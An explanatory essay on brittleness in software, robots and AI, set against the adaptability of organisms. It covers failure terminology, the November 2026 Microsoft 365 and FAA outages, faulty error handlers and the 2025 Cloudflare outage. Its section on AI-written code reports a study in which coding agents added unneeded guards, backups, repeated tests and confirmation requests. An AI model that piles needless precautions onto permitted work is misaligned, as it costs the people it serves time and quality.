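# Brittleness in computers, robots and AI systems, compared with the adaptability of living things

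## What brittleness is and what is being compared

Brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail abruptly and badly when conditions move slightly outside those its designers built or trained it for. The word comes from materials science, where a brittle material snaps after absorbing little energy, unlike a ductile one, which bends first. Engineers apply it to computer programs, robots and artificial intelligence, and often contrast these with living things. A dog that loses a leg is soon running on three, for example, while a program can stop because of one missing character. It is hard to say whether the contrast holds up in a fair comparison.

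A hypothetical company pays 4,000 people by running a payroll program once a month. One month, a personnel officer enters a new employee and leaves the start date blank. The program can't convert the blank into a date, so it halts and nobody gets paid. A clerk doing the same job by hand would have put that form aside, paid the other 3,999 people and phoned the personnel office.

### Fault, error, failure

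Dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, although the words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which starts with the service users receive and works back to causes. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

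The payroll run had two faults. The blank field came from outside, and it could do harm only because the program already contained the other fault, a line of code that assumed a date would always be there. That line had lain dormant for, say, eleven years until the blank activated it. The error was the invalid value in the computer's memory, and the failure was the 4,000 missing salaries. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. When a component does fail, its failure becomes a fault for the next one. In this case, the bank's software did not receive the payment file due at six o'clock. In a cascading failure this continues, with the loss of each part overloading or disabling another.

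Avižienis and his co-authors judge failure by what the system is for, which a written specification can get wrong. Suppose the payroll specification required a start date in every record and a halt if one was missing. Then the program did what the specification required, but the staff still went unpaid, and the fault is in the specification. The drawback of this definition is that failures can be, in the paper's words, "subjective and disputable".

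An error handler is the part of a program that runs when something has gone wrong and determines whether to retry, repair, switch to a backup or stop. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present, and a program can have a handler without achieving it. The payroll program's handler stopped the run at the first unreadable record, which makes sense if the whole file is corrupt but not for a single blank. Handlers can also contain faults, like any other code. Avižienis and colleagues use the term coverage for how effective a fault-tolerance technique is against the faults that occur in practice, and they regard gaps in coverage as a severe limit on how dependable a system can be.

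### Robustness and graceful degradation

Robustness is acceptable performance over a stated range of disturbances. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that a claim of robustness must specify four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The system is robust if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. Calling a system robust without specifying these tells us little. For the payroll, let the target be the share of staff paid on time, the modifier the number of incomplete records, the domain zero to forty such records, and the tolerance one percentage point. The clerk passes, since forty forms set aside out of 4,000 is exactly one per cent. The program does not,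 because it fails at the first incomplete record.

Some writers define robustness more demandingly. In *Building Robust Systems*, Sussman (2007), an MIT computer scientist who looks to biology for engineering ideas, uses it to mean acceptable behaviour over a larger class of situations than the designers anticipated. That is probably what most people admire in animals. It is awkward to test because nobody can list unanticipated situations in advance. In practice, a tester picks a disturbance the designers did not have in mind and still has to state the range.

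Robustness describes how a system performs within the range, while graceful degradation means that past the edge of the range it loses performance gradually as damage or load grows, instead of all at once. *Brittle System Analysis*, a 1999 paper by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh from General Electric's research laboratory, compares the performance curves of two systems. One performs very well up to a limit and then drops sharply. The other never performs as well but declines gradually. The paper defines brittleness as the ratio between performance within tolerance and performance outside it.

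By this measure, a system becomes more brittle if its ordinary performance improves and nothing else changes, although nobody is worse off. The measure therefore seems wrong as a verdict on a design, but it is better as a warning about how designs drift, because efficient components are often sensitive ones, and a system full of them performs better in normal use and worse everywhere else.

### Brittle is different from unreliable

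A system that rarely fails can still be brittle, while one that fails often may fail only mildly. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service". The payroll program is very reliable by this definition, with one failure in eleven years of monthly runs. The clerk might mistype a payslip every month and so be much less reliable, but the company hardly notices those mistakes, while the program's single failure affects everyone on the staff.

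Unreliability and brittleness tend to occur together in AI systems, which makes them easy to confuse. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) distinguished between them. The most celebrated AI systems of that time were unreliable because they failed orders of magnitude more often than safety-critical equipment is allowed to, even on data similar to what their designers had used. Brittleness concerns how systems perform on data outside that range.

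The clearest current treatment is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a robot's controls. The usual measure of an agent is the share of tasks it completes, and this number is the same for an agent that always fails at the same tasks and for one that fails at random. So the researchers score separately for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. (They use "reliability" for the whole bundle, which is wider than the 2004 definition.)

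Two of their formulas show that an agent can score well on robustness or consistency while solving few tasks. The robustness score is accuracy under a disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent that solves 40 tasks in 100, and still solves 40 after someone rewords the instructions, scores 1. An agent that drops from 95 to 57 scores 0.6, though it solves more tasks than the first agent both before and after the rewording. Consistency on a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails a task is still predictable, so its owner can avoid giving it that task.

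The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most still performed well when tools timed out or returned errors, but their sensitivity to mere rewording varied considerably. One would expect roughly the reverse from a human assistant, and an average success rate would not have shown this pattern.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

Redundancy means having several identical parts that can do the same job. Biologists use "degeneracy" to mean having structurally different parts that can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, illustrates the difference with a boat that has two engines, which is redundant, and one that has sails and oars, which is degenerate. A second engine helps if the first breaks down, but not if both draw bad fuel from the same tank.

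The same distinction applies in computing. Identical hardware channels protect against physical breakdown as long as their components fail independently. They don't protect against a design fault that shows up every time the same input arrives, so a second payroll server running the same program would have halted at the same blank. For such faults, Avižienis and colleagues recommend design diversity, in which the channels perform the same function through separate designs.

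Sussman illustrates redundancy with the kidneys. People have far more kidney capacity than they need, so losing one kidney causes no obvious trouble. His example of degeneracy is the hand, because if one finger is injured, the others can rearrange themselves to pick up a cup. In 2007 he thought that engineers almost never built in degeneracy on purpose. Design diversity comes close, but a backup channel that only duplicates the main one has a single job, while the fingers that take over for an injured one are needed for other things anyway.

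### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing a machine's worst case with an animal's average behavior makes the machine look more brittle. If an engineer searches for the tiny change to a photograph that will fool an image classifier, while a biologist watches a fox on an ordinary day, the classifier will look brittle and the fox very capable. Freiesleben and Grote make a similar distinction within machine learning, between natural shifts, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine, and adversarial ones, where someone designs the input to cause a mistake. Animals have worst cases too. A reed warbler, for example, will go on feeding a cuckoo chick much bigger than itself. Averages can also mislead, because they hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still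 have a good average.

An individual's ability to adapt is different from that of a population shaped by selection. It makes little sense to compare the crash of one server with a species' survival of a drought that kills most of its members. Sussman credits living systems with adapting "both individually and as an evolutionary ensemble", and each claim needs its own evidence. Selection also biases the sample in favor of living things, because the animals available for study descend from the ones that coped. Machines benefit less from being numerous. Sussman complains that almost everyone uses the same computer systems, so a weakness in one is a weakness in nearly all, whereas people vary. Carriers of the sickle-cell trait, for instance, have some resistance to malaria.

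Whether a system failed or recovered also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If an administrator types in the missing date and reruns the payroll by nine the next morning, Avižienis and colleagues allow both answers, because repair by an outsider is also fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the outsider. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post about software operations, applies this to incidents. Engineers can report that the system could not handle a new kind of failure, or that the system, people included, met a new kind of failure and adapted. The boundary is no easier to draw around AI. Pan, Hong and Xie insist in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that the deployed system includes data, tools, memory and human oversight along with the model.

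Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system has finite resources and therefore a boundary past which it can collapse. The people working in it keep anticipating trouble and adapting to cover the gaps, as when a hospital emergency department reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event. Because this mostly works, the people in charge tend to underestimate how brittle the underlying system is. A machine's good record may therefore be largely due to its operators. An animal in the wild has no technician, so a comparison with a machine has to either exclude the technicians' help or state that it is included.

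Adaptation is a change inside a system that responds to new conditions and restores or improves performance. It can happen within an individual's lifetime or over generations. A person who loses a finger learns to hold a pen differently within weeks, while a lineage of mammals needs many generations to grow thicker fur. In software, the rough equivalents are a running program routing around a failed server and developers releasing a new version the next year. A robot policy is the learned program that turns a robot's camera images, joint readings and instructions into movements. It may stay unchanged on the robot while its makers train a successor, which is adaptation over generations with engineers doing the selecting. Systems that modify themselves don't fit neatly into either category. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system makes to itself and keeps as a new version,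 which engineers then have to requalify.

What counts as new also depends on the timescale. Strictly, a condition is new to a machine if its designers and training data did not include it, and to an organism if neither it nor its ancestors had encountered it. A cut is not new in this sense, because the animal's ancestors were cut too and it inherited their ability to heal, much as a program contains responses to the cases its authors anticipated. Evidence that living things can handle new conditions has to come from injuries that neither they nor their ancestors had experienced.

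### Three readings of "fundamental"

People who call the gap between machines and organisms fundamental may mean that no digital machine could ever close it. That claim needs something like a proof. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) illustrates what such a proof might look like. In its example, a program that reads handwritten digits must meet a requirement that whenever it answers "2" for an image, it also answers "2" for every image within some fixed small distance. The example also assumes that steps within that distance can lead from any realistic image to any other. A series of these steps therefore connects a picture of a 2 to a picture of a 7. Since no step may change the answer, a program that calls the first picture a "2" must call the 7 a "2" as well. The only programs that meet the requirement answer "2" for every realistic image or for none.

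The theorem does not rule out weaker guarantees, such as a safety margin that varies from image to image. Its reasoning also does not depend on the classifier being digital, and would seem to apply equally to an animal sorting what it sees into food and not food. A proof that the gap is fundamental in this sense would have to apply to digital machines but not to organisms.

Another reading is that present methods cannot close the gap. Sussman wrote in 2007 that most software does not adapt as organisms do mainly because "we don't know how to do this generally". Such a claim is about the methods known at the time, and a new method can overturn it without raising any question of principle.

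The last possible reading is that engineers could build far less brittle machines but nobody finds it worth the money. Bush and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in a communications network, where reserving bandwidth reduces dropped calls but leaves room for fewer callers. Sussman accepts that redundancy and degeneracy look extravagant when priced on their own. He suspects that brittle infrastructure costs more in the end, through disasters and repeated rebuilding, but those costs come later and often fall on someone other than the builder.

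## Two outages in November 2026: Microsoft 365 and US air traffic control

On Thursday 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for most of a day. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country for more than four hours. The two outages had separate causes, but in each a routine step started the problem and a safeguard then spread it.

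### Microsoft 365

Microsoft (2026) published its final report on 20 November, five days after a preliminary one. The problem began in the gateway servers, which connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft services must pass through. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft rolled out a Windows fix for these servers only in July. The fix contained a defect that could make a server with many processor cores freeze under heavy load. The fix ran without incident for more than three months while the defect lay dormant, as the fault in the payroll program had.

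Three things raised the load on the servers in November. Planned maintenance had taken some of them out of service. The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated fault, which the final report corrects. About fifteen hours before the outage, an automatic system moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateways that Exchange was using, as it routinely does. Then North American offices reached their daily peak. The servers began to hang, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the official start as 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York). Microsoft maintains that the three conditions together were within normal limits and would not have caused any disruption without the defect.

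An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true. A hundred servers carry 60 units of work each, or 6,000 in all. A sound server can handle 120 units, but one with the defect hangs at 85. Maintenance removes 14 servers, Teams adds 10% to the work, and the midday peak then adds another 15%. The remaining 86 servers share 7,590 units, or about 88 each, which sound servers could handle but these cannot, so they start to hang. Each would have carried about 76 units without the maintenance, 80 without Teams or 77 without the peak, and the defect would not have caused a failure.

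When a gateway server stops responding, the service automatically sends its traffic to healthy servers. This works well when one machine breaks, because the others have spare capacity and users notice nothing. But here the other servers had the same defect and were close to the same limit. In the example, once ten servers have hung, the other 76 carry about 100 units each and hang sooner. Once 23 have hung, the load on each remaining server passes 120, which would overload even a server without the defect. In the real outage, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

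How the servers failed also mattered. An overloaded server that slows down or rejects some requests still serves some of its users, but one that hangs serves none and shifts its whole load to other servers. The fleet had plenty of redundancy, but a design fault shared across the servers defeated it.

Microsoft's barriers to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others also failed. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists this among the causes, along with the dormant bug and the reduced capacity. If the barriers had worked, the same defect and redistribution would presumably have disrupted service in North America for a morning without affecting Asia or Europe.

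### Why testing missed the defect

Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, reports that Microsoft tested the July fix mostly on older machines, whereas the defect tended to appear on recent servers with more cores and under particular workloads. The lab traffic also differed from live traffic. Defects that appear only on many-core machines often come from cores competing for the same data in memory, so a small test machine can run for weeks without triggering one.

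The final report adds that the defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from the standard Windows deployment. Because so many machines run the standard version, someone has a good chance of noticing a flaw in it early. This flaw existed only on Microsoft's own gateways, so nobody else could find it first.

Three months of trouble-free running probably made the fix look safer than it was. They were good evidence about how it handled the loads the servers had met, but hardly any evidence about higher loads. A claim of robustness needs to state the range it covers. Microsoft had tested the fix in the lab and then in service, but not at loads as high as those of a busy Thursday with 14% of the capacity missing.

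### Why recovery took most of a day

Restarting the servers did not help. Mail programs and phones had kept trying to connect, and the waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it came back. Rolling back the latest change, the usual remedy for a bad update, did not help either, because the faulty change was months old. Exchange Online also could not switch to another gateway, "for scale reasons".

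Engineers therefore had to prepare a targeted fix that restored the earlier code, and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, fifteen hours after the outage started. They took servers offline in groups, applied the fix, restarted them and let traffic return gradually, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. Webmail was back to normal worldwide at 14:17, and the impact ended at 16:10, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 on Saturday, after clearing the backlog of mail.

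By 07:20 UTC, after two in the morning in New York, the American peak that had helped to set off the outage was long over, but the gateways were still down. Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning one that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. In this case the backlog crashed each restarted server, so the gateways were unlikely to recover without intervention.

Published figures for the length of the outage vary, mainly because writers use different end times. Noureen gives more than twelve hours. Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail with it*, uses traffic, which ran 85% below normal for nearly 18 hours and then 19% above normal as queued mail arrived. The final report gives the longest period, almost 24 hours, which includes hours when many people could already read their mail.

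The outage affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Early accounts said no email was lost, but *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (Slashdot, 2026) describes a different outcome in the final report. All queued business mail arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes unopened for over 30 days expired and were returned to their senders as undeliverable. A security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late because it lacked current information about threats. The first notice to customers went out about twenty minutes after the widespread impact began.

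The worst known harm happened at a German theme park hotel. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the outage blocked the hotel's chlorine alerts and that 15 guests were injured. Microsoft's failure became a fault in the hotel's safety system, which is the chain from failure to fault that Avižienis and colleagues describe. The alarm depended on an email provider on another continent, and probably nobody had replaced it because it worked nearly every day.

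### US air traffic control

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave the fullest account of the second outage when he testified before a House committee on 1 December. He had not explained the cause in detail before, so his testimony supersedes the press accounts of November. *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Altoona Mirror, gives the sequence of events.

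The FAA was upgrading part of its network in El Dorado, Arkansas, and needed a new router to translate between older parts of the network and newer digital equipment. Technicians failed to install it on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, they again had trouble configuring it, because the main fibre-optic line they were connecting it to had an undiscovered fault. Bedford told the committee that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off what Bedford called a cascading event on a backup copper line.

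From there a flood of messages spread across much of the FAA's network. Such floods usually sustain themselves because network devices constantly exchange updates about which routes are open and forward the updates they receive, so a connection that keeps dropping and returning can trigger a new wave of messages each time. These messages then compete with the network's normal traffic. In this case radar and communications became unstable at 17 key air traffic control facilities, and the agency ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft at their departure airports. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the stop lasted more than four hours. It was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

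The Associated Press reported "thousands" of commercial flights halted on 13 November. This figure does not separate delayed flights from cancelled ones, and it leaves out any cancellations over the following weekend, when crews and aircraft may still have been in the wrong cities.

The trivial step was pushing through the settings of one device at one remote site. Bedford said he was surprised that it could have such an effect. The backup line, a safeguard, seems to have spread the damage. It was meant to keep the El Dorado site connected when the main line failed, and it did, but it also kept a router connected in a state that nobody had intended. Without the copper backup line, the bad fibre would probably have isolated the router, and the trouble might have stayed in Arkansas.

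Bedford's account is limited as evidence because it is one official's spoken explanation, given less than three weeks after the event. *FAA head testifies on Capitol Hill* (Rose, 2026) reports that he argued for $50 billion in funding at the same hearing, and blaming the outage on old equipment would have helped his case. Lawmakers pointed out that the FAA had not yet spent the $12.5 billion approved the year before. However, the details he gave do not especially help that case. The fault was in the fibre, the more modern of the two lines, and the trigger was the upgrade itself. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) adds that the person who triggered the ground stop was a contractor trying to solve a network problem.

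The ground stop and Microsoft's automatic redistribution were both responses to lost capacity. The redistribution moved the same demand onto fewer machines, while the ground stop cut demand to what the remaining capacity could handle. Cutting demand was very expensive, and the FAA could do it only because an aircraft at a gate is safe and can wait. Most email can wait too. Turning away some connections early on Thursday might have saved the rest, depending on how close the remaining servers already were to hanging.

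### The patching explanation

Officials have suggested that artificial intelligence is partly to blame for outages of this kind. They argue that AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did, and that attackers can use the same tools, so companies must release fixes sooner. That leaves less time for testing, and more of the fixes break something. Each step of this argument is plausible.

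But it can explain a particular outage only if somebody rushed a fix and more time would have made a difference.

The defect behind the Microsoft outage did arrive in a fix, but the known reason testing missed it is that the lab had the wrong hardware and the wrong traffic. Another month of tests in the same lab would very likely have found nothing, and the fix was then in service for more than three months, which is longer than most testing periods. The published accounts don't indicate that AI had found the flaw behind the fix, or that Microsoft shortened its tests. Haste could still have contributed indirectly, if a team with too many fixes to release never got round to buying newer test machines, but this is a guess.

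Recovery was hard because the bad change had been in place too long. Bad changes are easy to undo when they fail within the hour.

Hasty patching does not explain the air traffic outage. The technicians were installing a router as part of an upgrade, and there was no software flaw to patch. They had 23 days between the first attempt and the second. The technician may well have been under pressure to finish the job, as people on a second visit usually are, but such pressure existed long before AI. Hasty patching may have caused other outages, and it seems a reasonable general worry, but these two outages are poor evidence for it.

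### Who adapted

Neither technical system recovered on its own. Microsoft's automatic systems kept repeating the same response, which made the outage worse, and the company acknowledged that its recovery systems were not designed for a failure of this scale. People had to work out that restarts were futile, write a fix for a change that was too old to roll back, and find a way to return servers to service without the backlog overwhelming them. They also allowed more time for delivering incoming messages, so that mail could wait in the queue instead of bouncing.

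FAA controllers still had aircraft in the air when their radar and communications were unreliable. When radar fails, controllers can fall back on an older method, in which pilots report their positions by voice and controllers leave much more space between aircraft. This is slow and gets harder with every additional aircraft, which is a good reason to halt departures first. A ground stop is a standing procedure, so ordering one was not strictly improvisation. But somebody had to judge that departures should stop nationwide, using patchy data at 17 sites and without knowing about the router in Arkansas.

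In his theory of this kind of work, Woods uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to stretch when surprises push it towards the point where it can collapse. Unlike graceful degradation, it involves finding more capacity, for instance by calling in people, reassigning equipment or giving up less important goals.

*The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018) sets out the idea in terms of "units of adaptive behaviour", which can be people, teams, machines or organisations. Each unit has some capacity for manoeuvre, which is what it has left to handle the next demand. A unit behaves differently as it nears saturation, when that capacity runs out, so its ordinary record is a poor guide to how it will behave then. No unit can manage the risk of saturation alone. It depends on its neighbours to notice that it is running out of capacity and to share some of their own.

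Microsoft's redistribution was help of this kind, but it used the capacity of each failing server's neighbours without checking whether they had any to spare. The loss of servers to maintenance and the arrival of the Teams traffic had each reduced the fleet's spare capacity, but either alone was harmless, so there was little to alarm anyone. The events of Thursday morning also fit well with a pattern Woods calls decompensation, in which automatic compensation hides a growing problem until the compensation runs out, and the collapse then looks sudden.

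The theory's weakness is that it can explain nearly any outage afterwards as the saturation of some unit, but engineers cannot use it to locate the boundary beforehand. It is more useful as a list of things to measure. For instance, Microsoft could have tracked how many gateways it could lose at peak before the remaining ones exceeded the highest load they had ever carried. On 12 November this number would have been low, and anyone watching it might have postponed the maintenance or left Teams where it was.

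Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in hospitals, reached similar conclusions in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). According to Cook, complex systems always contain hidden flaws and run in a partly broken state. They keep working because they have many defences and because people make up for the flaws, so a catastrophe happens only when several failures coincide. He calls the people who do the work the adaptable element of such systems. One adaptation he lists, cutting back production gracefully when the system's performance changes, fairly describes a ground stop.

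Cook's best-known claim is that it is wrong to attribute an accident to a root cause. No single failure is enough to cause an accident, so picking one out reflects a wish for a simple culprit more than how the accident happened. He adds that hindsight distorts judgement, because once people know the outcome, they think the events leading up to it should have stood out. The objection applies to any reconstruction of these two outages, including the search for the trivial step in each. Installations fail all the time, and technicians presumably often force a stubborn setting through without causing problems, so the failed installation on 21 October may look like a warning only because we know what followed. Nobody can say how reckless the technician was without knowing how often the same decision turns out fine. Cook regards every such decision as a gamble, which people recognise only when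 it goes badly.

He goes too far, however, if he means that all the contributing causes matter equally. Singling out the latent defect, as the final report does, makes practical sense because Microsoft can remove it, whereas maintenance, Teams transfers and busy mornings will all happen again and Microsoft cannot do without them. Removing the defect prevents a repeat of this outage, but the same automatic redistribution could spread the effects of another hidden flaw in the gateways. Guarding against that means changing how the service redistributes load and isolates its regions, which is slower work. According to 365Fanatic, some of Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027, and some have no date yet.

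## Error handlers and backups that fail

In each of the November outages, a safeguard spread the problem it was meant to contain. Safeguards are prone to this because they rarely run. Ordinary code runs all day, so if the routine that saves a file has a defect, somebody complains within hours and a developer fixes it. The code that handles a failed save may not be needed for years. When it finally runs, the program is in an abnormal state that the developer could only imagine when writing the handler.

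Testing cannot easily make up for this, because failures occur in combinations. Suppose a program performs twenty operations, each of which can fail. A diligent team can test the one run in which everything works and the twenty in which a single operation fails. But if two operations fail and the order matters, there are 380 cases, and with three there are 6,840. Nobody lists all these cases or decides what the program should do in each.

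### The 2014 study of catastrophic failures

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, traced 198 failures in five widely used systems from the first fault to what users saw. The systems were the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and MapReduce, which runs large calculations. All five spread their work over a cluster of machines and are designed to survive the loss of individual machines. The researchers randomly sampled severe failures reported since 2010 in the projects' bug trackers. They left out bugs that the same person had reported and fixed, because these probably came from in-house testing. They reproduced 73 of the failures.

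A failure counted as catastrophic if it kept all or most users from using the system normally, for example because the whole cluster went down or hung, or because most users lost their data. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic. In 92% of these 48, the software correctly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code that received the signal handled it wrongly. Only 25% of the other 150 failures involved wrong error handling.

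| What turned the fault into a catastrophe | Failures (of 48) |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 12 |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 4 |
| The handler contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" note in place of a repair | 1 |
| The handler was wrong in a way that any test running it would have exposed | 11 |
| The handler did not allow for a complicated situation | 16 |
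| Error handling was not to blame | 4 |

Seventeen of the failures, or 35%, came from mistakes that a reviewer could have spotted without knowing how the system worked. In HDFS, for instance, each storage machine registers with a central machine when it starts. A programmer wanted storage machines to shut down if their software version was wrong. In Java, a failed operation throws an exception, and a "catch" block handles it. The programmer's catch block named the most general category of exception, so it responded to every problem, not just a wrong version. When the central machine had a momentary glitch, all the storage machines shut down.

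The "TODO" was in MapReduce, where the handler for a rare restart of the central scheduler only wrote a line to the log. Jobs hung, and the user who reported the failure had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes.

The complicated cases are more excusable. In one, a machine with faulty memory was reading files from HDFS. It miscalculated the checksums, short numbers used to detect corrupted data, and reported nearly every copy it read as corrupt. The central machine accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked good data as lost for every user. Accepting the reports would have been reasonable for almost any other checksum error.

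Of the 198 failures, 98% could be reproduced with three machines or fewer, although most had happened on large clusters. A unit test, a small automatic test of one piece of code, was enough to reproduce 77% of them. Finding the failures beforehand was much harder, because most needed more than one triggering event, and in 88% of those cases the order of events mattered. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that testers start with each error handler and construct a test that forces it to run, instead of trying sequences of events in the hope of reaching a bad handler. HDFS had 2,652 catch blocks to test, which is a lot of work but a finite amount.

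The researchers also wrote a checker called Aspirator, which examines a program's code without running it. It warns about handlers that are empty or only write to the log, that have "TODO" or "FIXME" in their comments, or that catch a broad category of exceptions and then shut the program down. It would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. The researchers then ran it on the latest versions of nine systems, and each run took less than 15 seconds. Aspirator found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of these findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

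Comments in the empty handlers help to explain them. One in HBase reads "Will never happen", but the exception could occur if a number overflowed. Another, in CloudStack, which manages cloud servers, reads "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Programmers under deadline pressure often write a handler only because the compiler requires one. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers.

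The 92% figure is partly to be expected, because these systems are designed to survive machine crashes, so a crash becomes a catastrophe mainly when the recovery code is wrong. Errors that the handlers dealt with correctly never reached the bug trackers, so the figure does not show how often handlers fail. HBase also supplied 21 of the 48 cases, which gives one project's habits a lot of weight. An earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system, cited in the paper for comparison, attributed 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures to faulty recovery. Bad error handling was also more common among severe failures there, but its share was far below 92%. The choice of systems does less to explain the number of trivial mistakes, such as empty handlers.

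### Error handling in code written by AI

AI agents now write whole software changes and propose them to projects as pull requests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 of these pull requests from five coding agents in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. For the merged changes they could build, they ran each project's tests and recorded which new lines the tests executed.

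Error handling was among the least tested code. In Java, the tests missed 16% of the new lines that assign a value to a variable, but 86% of the new lines inside error-handling blocks. In Python, the corresponding figures were 63% and 81%. The Python figure for error handling is better evidence because it is based on 1,356 lines, while the Java figure is based on only 43. Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure comparable changes written by people, so agents may be no worse than people in this respect.

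The agents' own tests did not help much. Fewer than half of the pull requests that changed ordinary code also changed the tests. In Python, three quarters of the pull requests that changed tests without raising coverage did add new tests, but these ran code other than the lines the agent had just written.

Agents also write handlers for problems that cannot occur. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 pairs of programming tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differ in one fact. In one version, the project might show that only one process writes to a file at a time, which makes a guard against colliding writes unnecessary. In the other version, that fact is missing or reversed. Even when the decisive fact was available, the agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. These precautions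 included extra guards, fallbacks, backups, repeated tests and requests for confirmation. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding them. Twenty developers who reviewed the work rated their satisfaction 1.27 points lower, on a five-point scale, when it contained such precautions.

Necessary checks are often missing, however. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), an analysis of 86,726 errors in programs written by seven models, found that weak input handling and missing boundary checks recurred. These studies used different models and tasks, so they do not prove that one model makes both mistakes in the same program. It would not be surprising if one did, since adding a guard is easier than knowing where a program needs one.

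Yuan and colleagues recommend handling even exceptions that "can never happen", because the developer may be wrong or a later change may make them possible. Luo and colleagues would count some of these handlers as unnecessary work. Which advice is right depends on how long the fact that rules out the failure will stay true. A guard is clutter if the language itself excludes the bad value, but it may be worth having if the exclusion depends on how another team currently calls the code. Even then, somebody has to test the guard, or it may run for the first time in an emergency.

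Checkers and compilers can now catch many careless error handlers. But the newer studies don't count outages, so they can't show whether bad error handling causes a smaller share of catastrophes than it did in 2014. The lack of testing is still a problem, even in machine-generated code.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025 much of the network stopped passing traffic, and the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to ThousandEyes' *The Internet Report* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

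Part of the company's software scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring program relies on a file that lists the traits, or features, it should consider. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare then sends it to every machine in the network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed some permissions in the database. The query did not state which database it wanted, and with the new permissions it began to return duplicate entries from a second one. The file normally held about 60 features, and the scoring program reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, but 60 features would have had to more than triple.)

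The program did detect that the file was too big. In Rust, the language of Cloudflare's newer traffic software, a function that can fail returns either a result or an error, and the programmer has to allow for both. The programmer used a standard shortcut called "unwrap", which takes the result if there is one and otherwise halts that part of the program. Requests that needed a bot score then received an error page. Java's rule that programmers must catch certain exceptions has a similar weakness, because a compiler can require a handler but cannot check whether it makes sense. Yuan and colleagues found that developers had checked for the error in all but one of the cases studied, but had often handled it carelessly.

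The previous file was fine, so the program could have rejected the new one, kept the old one in memory and raised an alarm. Bot scores would have been slightly out of date, and visitors would have noticed nothing. Engineers eventually did much the same by hand. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 an older file was in place and most traffic was flowing. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

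It took them so long partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The repeated failures and recoveries looked like an attack. An attack seemed even more likely when Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. Meanwhile, the debugging software used so much processing power collecting extra information about every unhandled error that it slowed down the requests that still worked.

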